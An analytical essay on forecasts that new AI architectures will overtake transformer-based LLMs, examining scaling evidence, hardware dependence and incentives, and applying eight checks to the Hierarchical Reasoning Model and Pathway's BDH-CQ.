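The methods that a new architecture has to beat used to improve more slowly. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet at recognizing images fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about fivefold every three years. The comparison with language models is rough because the fields and methods differ, but someone who learned in the 2010s how long a research lead lasts would probably overestimate it today.

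The figure of 216 is still very rough. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, which gave annual gains of about 5, 4 and 20 times. Including statistical error, the annual gain could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times, and the three-year gain from 1 to 125,000 times. They also assumed that better methods save the same proportion of computation in small and large models, because they didn't have enough data to test this.

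Researchers can also apply many of the improvements to a rival architecture. Better data, for example, may help a state-space model as much as a transformer. If half the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, carries over, the rival needs a gain of only √216, or about 15 times, from improvements of its own. That is still large, but it is a much more realistic research goal.

Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of its four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on the programming test WeirdML V2. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that Epoch suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A rival architecture might benefit from targeting a neglected area like this, but success there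 would not mean it had overtaken LLMs overall.

Forecasters can underestimate language models even when they expect them to keep improving. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line through the scores up to September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress, probably because it didn't account for the arrival of reasoning models.

### Small experiments are a poor guide

Researchers usually try a new design on a small scale first, and its advantage often changes as the model grows. The usual way to express that advantage is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. Gundlach and colleagues treat this gain as a function of computation. If the old method needs computation C to reach some level, the new one needs

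C / f(C)

A gain of f(C) = 4 means that the new method needs a quarter as much compute. If f is the same at every C, one small test is enough to measure the gain. Otherwise, a small test shows the gain only for small models.

Gundlach and colleagues measured f for the most important architecture change in recent language modelling, from the LSTM to the transformer. An LSTM reads a text in order and carries a memory forward from word to word. The researchers trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million, all on the same web text. They compared how much computation each design needed to reach the same loss. Since no model can predict text perfectly, they measured loss above an estimated floor of 1.9.

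| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Loss 3.4 above the floor | 7.9 times |
| Loss 2.5 above the floor (a better model) | 29 times |
| Typical budgets of 2017, extrapolated | About 77 times |

The curves fitted to the results explain why. The loss above the floor was 86.2 × C^−0.093 for the transformer and 39.7 × C^−0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that f grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Ten times as much computation therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9.

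Most later changes to the transformer did much less. The researchers removed or replaced improvements such as newer ways to represent word order and to keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Most of these gave less than a twofold gain each, and their combined gain showed almost no sign of growing with scale. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the switch to transformers, gives 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times.

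Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale. This is good evidence for people who expect a new architecture to matter. If the estimate is right, a successor that brought a similar gain would raise efficiency more than years of minor improvements.

But the larger numbers depend heavily on extrapolation from tiny models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the changes they studied together produced a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, that gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to a measured point. They also found very little research on how to scale up LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers. LSTMs might have done better with as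 much research.

There may also be more exceptions. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that estimate gains of 7 and 20 times, growing with the size of the training run.

A forecaster who judges a new design from a small run can err in either direction. Suppose two designs each have a gain of 1.2 over the transformer in a run of 10¹⁷ operations. The first design's gain stays constant, while the second's grows at the rate the transformer's did. In a run of 10²⁵ operations, the first design's gain is still 1.2 and the second's is about 200. No single test at the smaller size could distinguish them. A sceptic who dismissed both as minor tweaks would have missed the most important design in a decade. A design with such growing gains might even look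 slightly worse than a transformer in the small run.

Good results in small models can also disappear at larger scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor training data helped small runs, but sufficiently large runs did best with unfiltered data. MiniMax's hybrid models also lost their early promise when scaled up. An advocate who sets a date from small-model results is guessing how those results will change as scale grows by many powers of ten.

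Forethought thinks that major improvements get easier to spot as budgets grow. If the transformer were still undiscovered, even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale. That seems right, so a real successor probably won't stay hidden for long once someone runs it at large scale. But the organizations that can best afford such runs are mostly the ones already selling LLMs.

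### Chips and software suit the incumbent

A good design can also lose because it runs badly on the computers people have. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but training a network consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and ordinary processors were bad at it. Graphics chips, developed for video games and films, were good at it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

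Symbolic AI had the advantage in those decades. Its researchers had two languages designed for logic, LISP and Prolog, while neural-network researchers mostly had to write their own low-level code. Special-purpose machines, including those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, also suited logic programming much better than neural networks.

Transformers have the advantage now. Hooker describes how a more recent challenger, the capsule network, struggled. It was designed to represent how the parts of an object fit together, and it ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips optimized for multiplying matrices. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the same could happen to text diffusion if chip makers design mainly for transformers.

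Dependence on existing hardware matters most for short forecasts. In 2020 Hooker estimated that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Chipmakers also need to expect a use that will last more than three years. An architecture predicted to overtake LLMs by the end of 2028 therefore has to run on chips that companies have already designed or started to design, and most of those suit LLMs.

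The hardware lottery is a plausible explanation, but Hooker admits it is hard to test, because nobody can find out how an idea would have done on different machines. The hardware lottery also explains some failures better than others. Networks that imitate the brain's electrical spikes may well need different chips, but JEPA's encoder and predictor are ordinary neural networks that run well on the same chips as LLMs, so hardware is a weak explanation in their case.

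### Incumbents copy what works

LLM developers can often adopt the useful part of a rival idea without replacing their models. Alibaba's Qwen team did this with linear attention. The leading companies are also working on world models. At the start of 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans to build "massive generative models that simulate the world", according to the publication Transformer. A forecast that an idea will displace LLMs can therefore miss even if the idea is important.

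Neurosymbolic AI is the most disputed example. In May 2026 METR updated its graph of the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a human engineer. The latest model could complete tasks of about 16 hours with a 50% success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued that much of the recent advance probably came from symbolic tools such as code interpreters, and called it another vindication of neurosymbolic AI. He also pointed out, correctly, that the graph doesn't show what caused the improvements, so it doesn't support his own explanation. If he is right about the tools, they improved the same models he expected them to expose as inadequate.

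If a start-up publishes its method, richer competitors can copy it, but if it keeps the method secret, outsiders can't check its claims. *Transformer* mentions at least one company that is pursuing an alternative to LLMs without telling anyone what it is doing.

Some designs are too different to add to an LLM. A model that never predicts tokens would need training from scratch. The large laboratories could still do that themselves if scaling stopped working. The forecast about the architecture would then be right, but the winner might well be OpenAI or Google rather than the start-up that promoted the idea.

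### Vague wording and sliding dates

"Overtake" can mean at least four things, from being cheaper at one task to reaching human-level generality first. If each had a 20% chance of happening by the deadline, independently of the others, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%. The real events are not independent, but a forecaster who can choose the meaning afterwards still has much better odds than one who has to choose it beforehand, and a forecaster who never records a miss has little reason to become more careful. Even the two professors who bet on transformers left "Transformer-like" undefined.

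Moving the deadline has a similar effect. A forecaster who repeats "within five years" every two years always has at least three years left on the latest forecast. LeCun's five-year deadline slipped this way between 2023 and 2025.

Forecasters sometimes have good reason to push back their dates. If a successor is equally likely to arrive in any year, its expected arrival date moves back a year for every year that passes without one. But in that case, the forecaster should have given a probability instead of a deadline. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance each year should say 10%, and then a year without a successor would count only slightly against them.

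### Early dates attract money

Investors have good reason to prefer an early date. An investor who wants a return of 30% a year needs a company's value to multiply by about 2.2 over three years (1.3³), but by about 13.8 over ten (1.3¹⁰). If two founders promise the same eventual business, the one who promises it in three years can therefore justify about six times the valuation today. This distorts the public record even when founders are honest, because those who expect the earliest date tend to raise the most money and get the most press coverage.

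There is little direct evidence that the incentive to raise money drives the forecasts about architecture. LeCun first made his five-year forecast in 2023, when he was a salaried scientist at Meta and wasn't raising money for a start-up. After he founded AMI Labs, the company asked investors for time and promised very little. VERSES, which ran a full-page advertisement, fits this explanation better, but it gave no date. The incentive is real, but sincere optimism seems to explain more in the best-known cases.

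### Did the rivals simply lack money?

An advocate could accept all of this and still argue that the rivals lost because nobody funded them. History offers some support, since neural networks were a sound idea for decades before suitable computers existed. Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that a better architecture might show most of its advantage only in expensive training runs, so a small laboratory could have the transformer's successor and be unable to afford to prove it.

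Lack of funding is a better defense of a design than of its predicted date, because anyone who predicts that a design will win in three years is also predicting that somebody will pay for it in time. Nor does lack of funding explain every failure. MiniMax could afford to try a hybrid at a large scale, and found that it had weaknesses in reasoning.

Recent funding makes the argument easier to test. According to Hooker, one estimate put the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at over $12 million. The $1.03 billion that AMI Labs raised would cover about 85 training runs at $12 million each, though much of it will go to salaries, robots and failed experiments. GPT-3 was far from useful for most work, but it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which persuaded many people that the approach had a future. If JEPA has similar promise, AMI Labs should be able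 to afford an equally convincing demonstration.

Investors thought the possible reward justified the risk, and they may have been paying largely for LeCun's reputation, so the funding does not show that the design is good. The money also can't quickly make up for the years of practice that developers have had with transformers. If AMI Labs and similar companies spend their billions and still have no impressive general system by 2030, a lack of money will no longer be a good explanation, although their supporters will be able to say that the LLM companies had even more.

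### LLM companies make some of the same mistakes

Forecasts from the LLM side have several of these faults too. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki considers an avalanche of advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027. He did not say how many advances that would take, and because he called it only conceivable, he can't be wrong if it doesn't happen. He also expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's measure of prediction error, now below 0.8, reaches 0.68 to 0.7, but he says he doesn't know what they will be, so there is no test for whether they have arrived. Fundraising is not the obvious motive, since he was arguing for limits on development.

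Small tests can mislead people about LLMs as well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares OpenAI's figures for how its models do on the company's own research work with forecasts from independent groups, including *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that the models could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam argues that this is because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messier.

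By contrast, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Naam and Zvi can both be right, because Naam is looking at the length of tasks and Zvi at the pace of improvement. People can therefore call the same scenario too fast or too slow, depending on which measure they choose.

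People who forecast LLM progress can extrapolate from a long series of measurements, though they have still erred in both directions. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who predict a successor have no such trend to extrapolate, because no rival has yet come close enough to the leading LLMs on general tasks for anyone to plot how fast it is catching up.

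## How can you test a claim that a named architecture is about to leap ahead?

You can test such a claim by restating it as a prediction that could prove false, then looking for evidence that a winning design should be able to produce. The most useful evidence is a fair comparison with a transformer at several sizes. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which drew a lot of attention in June 2025, had a real but narrow strength that owed little to its hierarchy. BDH-CQ, an August 2026 model from a company that calls its designs "post-transformer", has not yet had the tests that would settle its case.

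### Eight checks, in order

An outsider can do the first two in minutes and most of the others by reading the paper closely.

1. Rewrite the claim with a date and a resolution criterion. "Architecture X will drive the next leap in AI" can't fail. "On 31 December 2029, a model built mainly from X layers will lead the Epoch Capabilities Index by at least three points" can. The bet also needs a rule for secret designs.

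2. Find out whether the developers could have seen the test. Puzzles that have been online for years can slip into the training data, and even careful researchers tend to keep whichever version of a model does best on them. For this reason *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's ARC-AGI contest, gives top scores only on hidden puzzles.

3. Compare the design with a transformer that had the same data, the same computation and as much tuning. Tuning means trying out settings, such as how far each training step moves the parameters. A team that tries 200 settings for its own design and one for the transformer is partly measuring its own effort.

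4. Look for ablations, which remove or replace one part at a time. A system with five new features may owe its score to the least original of them.

5. Ask for results at three or more sizes, and compare how fast each design improves.

6. Check breadth. A design that is going to overtake LLMs has to write programs and answer ordinary questions as well as solve puzzles.

7. Look for replication by people who are neither authors nor investors, preferably with released code. Running a company's own service again can confirm a score but can't explain it.

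8. Estimate what a frontier-scale training run would cost, and ask who would pay for it before the deadline.

The fifth check guards against misleading results from small models. Researchers usually plot loss against computation C, both on logarithmic scales. If

loss above the floor = A × C^−α

the results fall on a straight line, and α is its steepness. A straight line fits any two points, so the third size is the first that can show the line is wrong.

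Suppose a transformer's loss above the floor is 2.00 after 10¹⁸ operations, 1.60 after 10¹⁹ and 1.28 after 10²⁰, while a new design scores 1.80, 1.53 and 1.30 (lower is better). The new design is 10% ahead in the smallest run, and a press release reporting only that run would be accurate. By the third run, the new design is slightly behind. If both trends continue to 10²⁵ operations, its loss above the floor will be 0.58 and the transformer's 0.42.

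For the eighth check, the cost of the chips is roughly

cost = C / (operations per second) × price per second

An Nvidia H200 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At $3 per chip per hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $210 million, excluding salaries, data, failed experiments and the reinforcement learning that follows. A company that has raised $20 million and promises to lead the field in two years is therefore also predicting that it will soon raise much more money.

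### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that HRM solved 40.3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original 2019 version of the benchmark. HRM had only 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 21.2%. Wang and colleagues described HRM as a potential "transformative advancement toward universal computation". Their claim fails the first check because they gave no date or test for it.

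Wang and colleagues started from a real limitation of transformers, which can do only a fixed amount of processing in one pass. LLMs get around this by writing out intermediate steps in a chain of thought, which Wang and colleagues called a crutch. Their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) does the extra steps internally.

It has two modules. A fast one, L, updates its state at every step, and a slow one, H, updates only at every T-th step:

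every step: z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

every T-th step: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the puzzle in numerical form, and z_L and z_H are the two modules' internal states. The designers took the idea from the brain, where some regions work on longer timescales than others. In a Sudoku, the slow module is supposed to hold the overall plan while the fast one works out what follows from it. The slow module then revises the plan and the fast one starts again, although nothing forces the trained network to divide the work this way.

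HRM runs both modules inside an outer loop. After each pass, it produces a complete answer and a score for whether to stop. If it continues, the next pass starts from the internal states of the last one. During training, software compares the answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the parameters.

According to *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), each HRM module is a stack of four transformer layers, so HRM was not a complete departure from the transformer. The network has only eight layers, but one pass makes four fast updates and two slow ones, equivalent to 24 layers of processing. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 384 layers.

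### What ARC Prize found

After posts about HRM on X passed 4 million views, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested it. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives the original public score as 41%. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden puzzles. On 120 hidden puzzles from the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 2%, which is two or three puzzles.

The fall from 41% to 32% is less serious than it looks, because sampling error alone is about nine points either way with 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize had not matched the two sets for difficulty. ARC Prize would have expected roughly 10% or less from a model that had only memorised the public puzzles. HRM therefore did reasonably well on the second check, and 32% was impressive for such a small model.

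It did much worse on the third. The testers replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the system unchanged. With no tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM. HRM used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

The ablations showed that much of the score came from an outer loop that the original paper hardly discussed, and little from the hierarchy in the model's name. Going from one pass of the loop to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both used only one pass to answer.

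ARC Prize also examined HRM's training data, which included the worked examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, though not the answers to their test grids. When the testers trained HRM on those examples alone, without the other 560 puzzles, it still scored 31%. So most of its ability came from practising on the puzzles it was about to face rather than from general skills learned elsewhere.

This was within the rules, but it makes the comparison with LLMs less favorable to HRM. An LLM gets a new puzzle's examples in its prompt and has to infer the rule without further training. When HRM answers, it gets only the test grid and an identification number, and relies on having learned during training which rule goes with that number. It therefore has to be trained again before it can solve a new puzzle.

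### Later tests, and the Tiny Recursive Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (October 2025), a critical follow-up with almost the same title, went further and removed the slow module. A single eight-layer module that updated at every step did about as well as the original two modules.

That month Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published a much simpler version called the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reported scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than HRM on both and higher than LLMs such as DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper won first prize for papers in that year's ARC contest.

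TRM has some of HRM's weaknesses. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested the copy of TRM that ARC Prize had used for verification. It scored 40% when it attempted 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, such as rotated or recoloured ones, and took a majority vote. With a single attempt it scored 29.25%. When the researchers gave it the wrong puzzle identification numbers but left the grids unchanged, it scored zero.

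Roye-Azar and colleagues also checked the model's answers after each round of repetition. It scored 38.25% after one round and 40.5% after four, so the first round produced nearly all of its final accuracy. That is odd for a model promoted for its repeated reasoning, though repetition may still have helped it learn. They limit the finding to this one copy of the model.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, gave HRM nearly finished Sudoku puzzles, some with a single empty cell. HRM sometimes got them wrong, and on such easy puzzles it kept a correct solution only about 75% of the time. Its training method assumes that the internal state stops changing once it reaches the answer, but the model had trained only on extremely hard puzzles and had never learned to keep a finished puzzle unchanged.

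On hard puzzles, HRM's error usually stayed flat for many passes and then dropped to zero in one. Ren and Liu concluded that HRM was guessing repeatedly until it hit on a consistent solution, not improving its answer step by step. Guessing can still be a good method for Sudoku. They raised HRM's accuracy on a hard Sudoku set from 55.0% to 59.9% by adding easier puzzles to the training data, and to 96.9% by also making its guesses more varied.

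*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, September 2026) made the fairest comparison, retraining these models on the same data and giving them the same tests. It included an ordinary transformer with no repetition, a later variant called URM, and the team's own model of 13.6 million parameters. The ARC-AGI-1 scores allow two attempts at each puzzle.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes |
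|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without repetition | 33.5% | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| HRM | 40.3% | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| TRM | 44.6% | 87.4% | 80.0% |
| URM | 53.25% | 77.6% | 80.2% |
| Their own model | 59.5% | 98.4% | 84.7% |

Repetition makes a large difference on Sudoku and mazes. But on ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark that made HRM famous, HRM beat the plain transformer by only seven points, which fits ARC Prize's earlier result. Each older model kept its own training recipe, so the table compares architectures and training recipes together.

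Other experiments in the same study show how much the training method matters. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained one network on arithmetic puzzles and varied only which rounds of repetition the training signal passed through. Two settings that used the same number of rounds scored 17.9% and 71.2% on unfamiliar puzzles. A paper that compared a well-trained new architecture with a badly trained transformer could easily report a gap that large and credit it to the design. Separate fast and slow modules helped slightly on some tasks and hurt on others.

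Much of the original work survived these tests. Very small networks can solve hard logic puzzles by running the same layers many times, and other groups have reproduced this. The idea has also been applied to language. *Mimir* (2026) describes a language model with 1.38 billion parameters, not counting its token table, that uses a text version of HRM, and classes the design as a looped transformer. The Information reported the same kind of design for GPT-6 Astra. If the report is right, one of the most advanced models now uses repeated layers, and it is still an LLM. Shakhvalieva and colleagues see a modest future for the small puzzle solvers as tools that an LLM could use for narrow problems.

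HRM did well to get this much scrutiny. Sapient had published its code, so outsiders could take the model apart within months.

### BDH-CQ

Pathway, an AI company in Palo Alto, announced its BDH-CQ model on 11 August 2026. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) report in *BDH-CQ* that the model, with 150 million parameters, solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or 29.5%, at $0.0007 per puzzle. Pathway (2026) advertised this as about 11 times cheaper than running GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, on its low-effort setting.

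The model works in two stages. It first processes a puzzle's worked examples one after another and updates a memory S:

S ← U(S, example)

It then loads the test grid into a workspace H and repeats

H ← F(H, S)

a set number of times before it produces the answer. The memory works much like the running table in linear attention, and the second stage resembles HRM's outer loop. Nothing changes the model's parameters along the way. BDH-CQ doesn't need identification numbers and, according to the paper, never trained on the evaluation puzzles' examples. It can therefore try a puzzle it has never met, which HRM and TRM can't, and that is a real advance on them.

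BDH-CQ passes none of the eight checks outright and passes three in part: hidden tests, ablations and replication.

BDH-CQ's headline score comes from public puzzles, whereas ARC Prize tests frontier models such as Luna on hidden ones. HRM scored about a fifth lower on hidden puzzles than on public ones. If BDH-CQ's score fell by the same proportion, it would be about 23%, against 34.2% for Luna. The paper also reports about 60% on a second collection, ConceptARC, but that was part of the training data.

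The better evidence comes from new puzzles that the team generated with a program after the model had finished training. BDH-CQ extended lines to a boundary correctly in all 48 cases, including distances longer than any in the examples. It was much worse at sorting bars by height. Given examples with two to four bars, it sorted five almost every time but eight in only 1 of 24 cases. When a puzzle required it to swap two colours and also move the pattern, it failed all 72 times. Engdahl and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these failures, but they built the model and wrote the tests themselves.

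*BDH-CQ* (2026) doesn't compare its model with a matched transformer, and its only ablation of the model itself varies the amount of repetition, which raises the score from 21% at low effort to 29.5% at high. The paper therefore doesn't show what the memory contributes, or whether ordinary attention would do as well in its place. In a critique on the paper's Hugging Face page, a reader asked for these comparisons, with a transformer and two other designs at 150 million parameters. Outsiders can't easily run them, because Pathway keeps the dimensions, the update rules and the full training recipe secret.

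### Is it really eleven times cheaper?

The cost figure is less certain than the score. Engdahl and colleagues first calculate a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle from 0.85 seconds on an H200 chip at $3 an hour. Later they give $0.00265 per puzzle for the standard setting, with the same 118 puzzles solved, and don't explain the difference. The second figure may include the cost of running the public service. At the higher cost, BDH-CQ is about three times cheaper than Luna instead of eleven times.

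Two small transformers make the comparison even less favorable to BDH-CQ. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes one that trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single gaming graphics card. If the 67 cents covers all 400 public puzzles, each puzzle cost about $0.0017, including training. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a standard transformer, half the size of BDH-CQ, that took a little over four hours on one chip to train and answer the puzzles.

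| System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Approximate cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| BDH-CQ, lower figure | 29.5% (public) | $0.0007 |
| BDH-CQ, higher figure | 29.5% (public) | $0.0027 |
| Vakde's transformer, with training | 44% (public) | $0.0017 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34.2% | $0.008 |
| Cognizant's transformer, with training | 76% (public) | $0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97–98% | $0.50–0.60 |

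The prices for Luna and the two large models come from TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT*, and the Cognizant figure assumes $3 an hour. Both small transformers, like HRM, trained on the evaluation puzzles' examples and would have to train again for a new set of puzzles. BDH-CQ would not, so neither transformer is the matched comparison it needs. But they do show that a low price on this benchmark doesn't prove an architecture is better, because ordinary transformers that only solve these puzzles can also be very cheap.

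The prices also aren't directly comparable, because Pathway counts only the rental of its chips, while OpenAI's price has to cover its other costs and any profit. Pathway acknowledges that BDH-CQ specialises in visual puzzles, whereas its commercial rivals are general-purpose. Spending the savings on more attempts wouldn't close the gap in accuracy, because BDH-CQ returned identical answers when the team repeated identical requests.

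ARC-AGI-1 no longer distinguishes between the top models. ARC Prize lists ten at 98.5%, including GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. Luna scored 90.7% in a test dated 30 July, and even the small Inkling 2 Mini scored 84.5%. When Wang and colleagues published HRM, 40% was enough to beat some well-known LLMs. Fourteen months later, BDH-CQ was competing with a small LLM on its low-effort setting.

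### Who has checked it, and could it scale?

Two outside researchers, one from Bielik AI and one from New York University, sent the puzzles to Pathway's service and got the same 29.5%. They did not have access to the model's parameters, and both are co-authors of the paper. Łukasz Kaiser, who helped write the 2017 transformer paper, also reports replicating the results. Pathway's press release quotes him on this and lists him among the company's investors and advisers. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* called the verification independent, which is too generous. The score is probably right, since several people obtained it, but nobody outside Pathway has tested whether the architecture is the reason for it.

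Engdahl and colleagues make their most important claim in two sentences near the end of the paper. They write that early experiments "confirm Transformer-like scaling laws" from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters, but they give no loss values or graph.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token and uses about 20 tokens per parameter. A full run at 600 billion parameters would therefore take about 4 × 10²⁵ operations and cost around $90 million in chip time. A company that had paid for such a run would have good reason to show the results. Live Science describes 600 billion parameters as a size Pathway plans to reach, so the early experiments were probably short.

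Even if BDH-CQ's scaling is "transformer-like", that would not show that it is about to overtake transformers. If its loss falls at the same rate as a transformer's, any lead it has in small models stays the same in large ones. Pathway would need to show either that BDH-CQ improves faster with scale than the transformer, as the transformer did compared with the LSTM, or that it has a large constant lead.

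The architecture is also untested on a broad range of tasks. Pathway earlier reported that a different BDH system solved 97.4% of very hard Sudokus, and that o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 solved none. It took the LLM scores from the HRM paper of June 2025, so they are weak evidence about LLMs in late 2026. Shakhvalieva and colleagues also reached 98.4% on the same kind of puzzle with repeated transformer layers. The company says it will move on to language, mathematics and the harder ARC benchmarks, and those results will show whether the claim holds.

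### How far should a result move you?

Bayes' rule turns a piece of evidence into a change in probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true / chance of it if the claim is false)

If a named design gets a 10% share of the historical estimate, its chance of taking over within three years is roughly 2.5%, or odds of 1 to 39. If a result is five times more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, the odds rise to 5 to 39, which is a probability of 5/44, or about 11%. The claim is then more than four times as likely as before, but still probably false.

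Raising the odds fivefold takes more than a good score. An outside group might train the new design and a well-tuned transformer at three sizes, spanning a hundredfold range of computation, and find that the new design's lead grows at each step on several kinds of task. Perhaps half of all designs that will take over would pass such a test, and perhaps one in ten of the others would, which gives a factor of five. Both fractions are guesses, but writing them down makes an enthusiast consider how often a design that won't take over would do just as well.

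By that standard, BDH-CQ's announcement should change the estimate very little. Start-ups whose designs go nowhere also publish respectable scores, achieved at low cost, on benchmarks that suit them. If a future winner is one and a half times as likely as those start-ups to make such an announcement, the estimate rises from 2.5% to 3.7%. The missing comparison with a transformer lowers it, because a company with a favourable result would probably have published it. The starting figure of 2.5% was also generous, since it was the share for a whole family of small recurrent designs and BDH-CQ is only one of them. An estimate of 1% to 4% seems reasonable.

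New evidence can also reverse an earlier update. Someone who was too impressed by HRM's paper and raised their probability that HRM would take over to 11% should have lowered it when ARC Prize's transformer nearly matched HRM. If that result was four times as likely for a design that would not take over as for one that would, the probability falls back to about 3%.

Enthusiasts can overestimate a claim's probability by counting the same evidence twice. Two independent results, each five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, would raise the probability from 2.5% to 39%. But the press release, the Live Science article and the TechRadar article all describe the same 118 puzzles, so they count as one result.

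Sceptics also need to decide in advance what would persuade them, or they will find a fault in every new result. For BDH-CQ, a hidden-test score close to 29.5% would be a modest start. A released language model with a few billion parameters would count for much more if outsiders found that it beat a transformer trained with the same data and computation. So would published scaling curves that showed the architecture's lead widening from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters.

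The strongest evidence for any design, short of it overtaking LLMs, would be a general-purpose model that came close to the leading LLMs on several broad rankings while using far less computation to train. It would also be strong evidence if one of the largest laboratories chose the design for its next main model, because that laboratory would have seen private tests at scale and would be risking hundreds of millions of dollars on the results. Either could justify multiplying the odds by 20 or more. Starting from a probability of 2.5%, multiplying the odds by 39 makes them even.

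If sceptics wait until the new design tops every ranking, there will be nothing left to predict. In the summer of 2017, two years before the transformer dominated its field, these checks would have given good reason to raise estimates of its chances.
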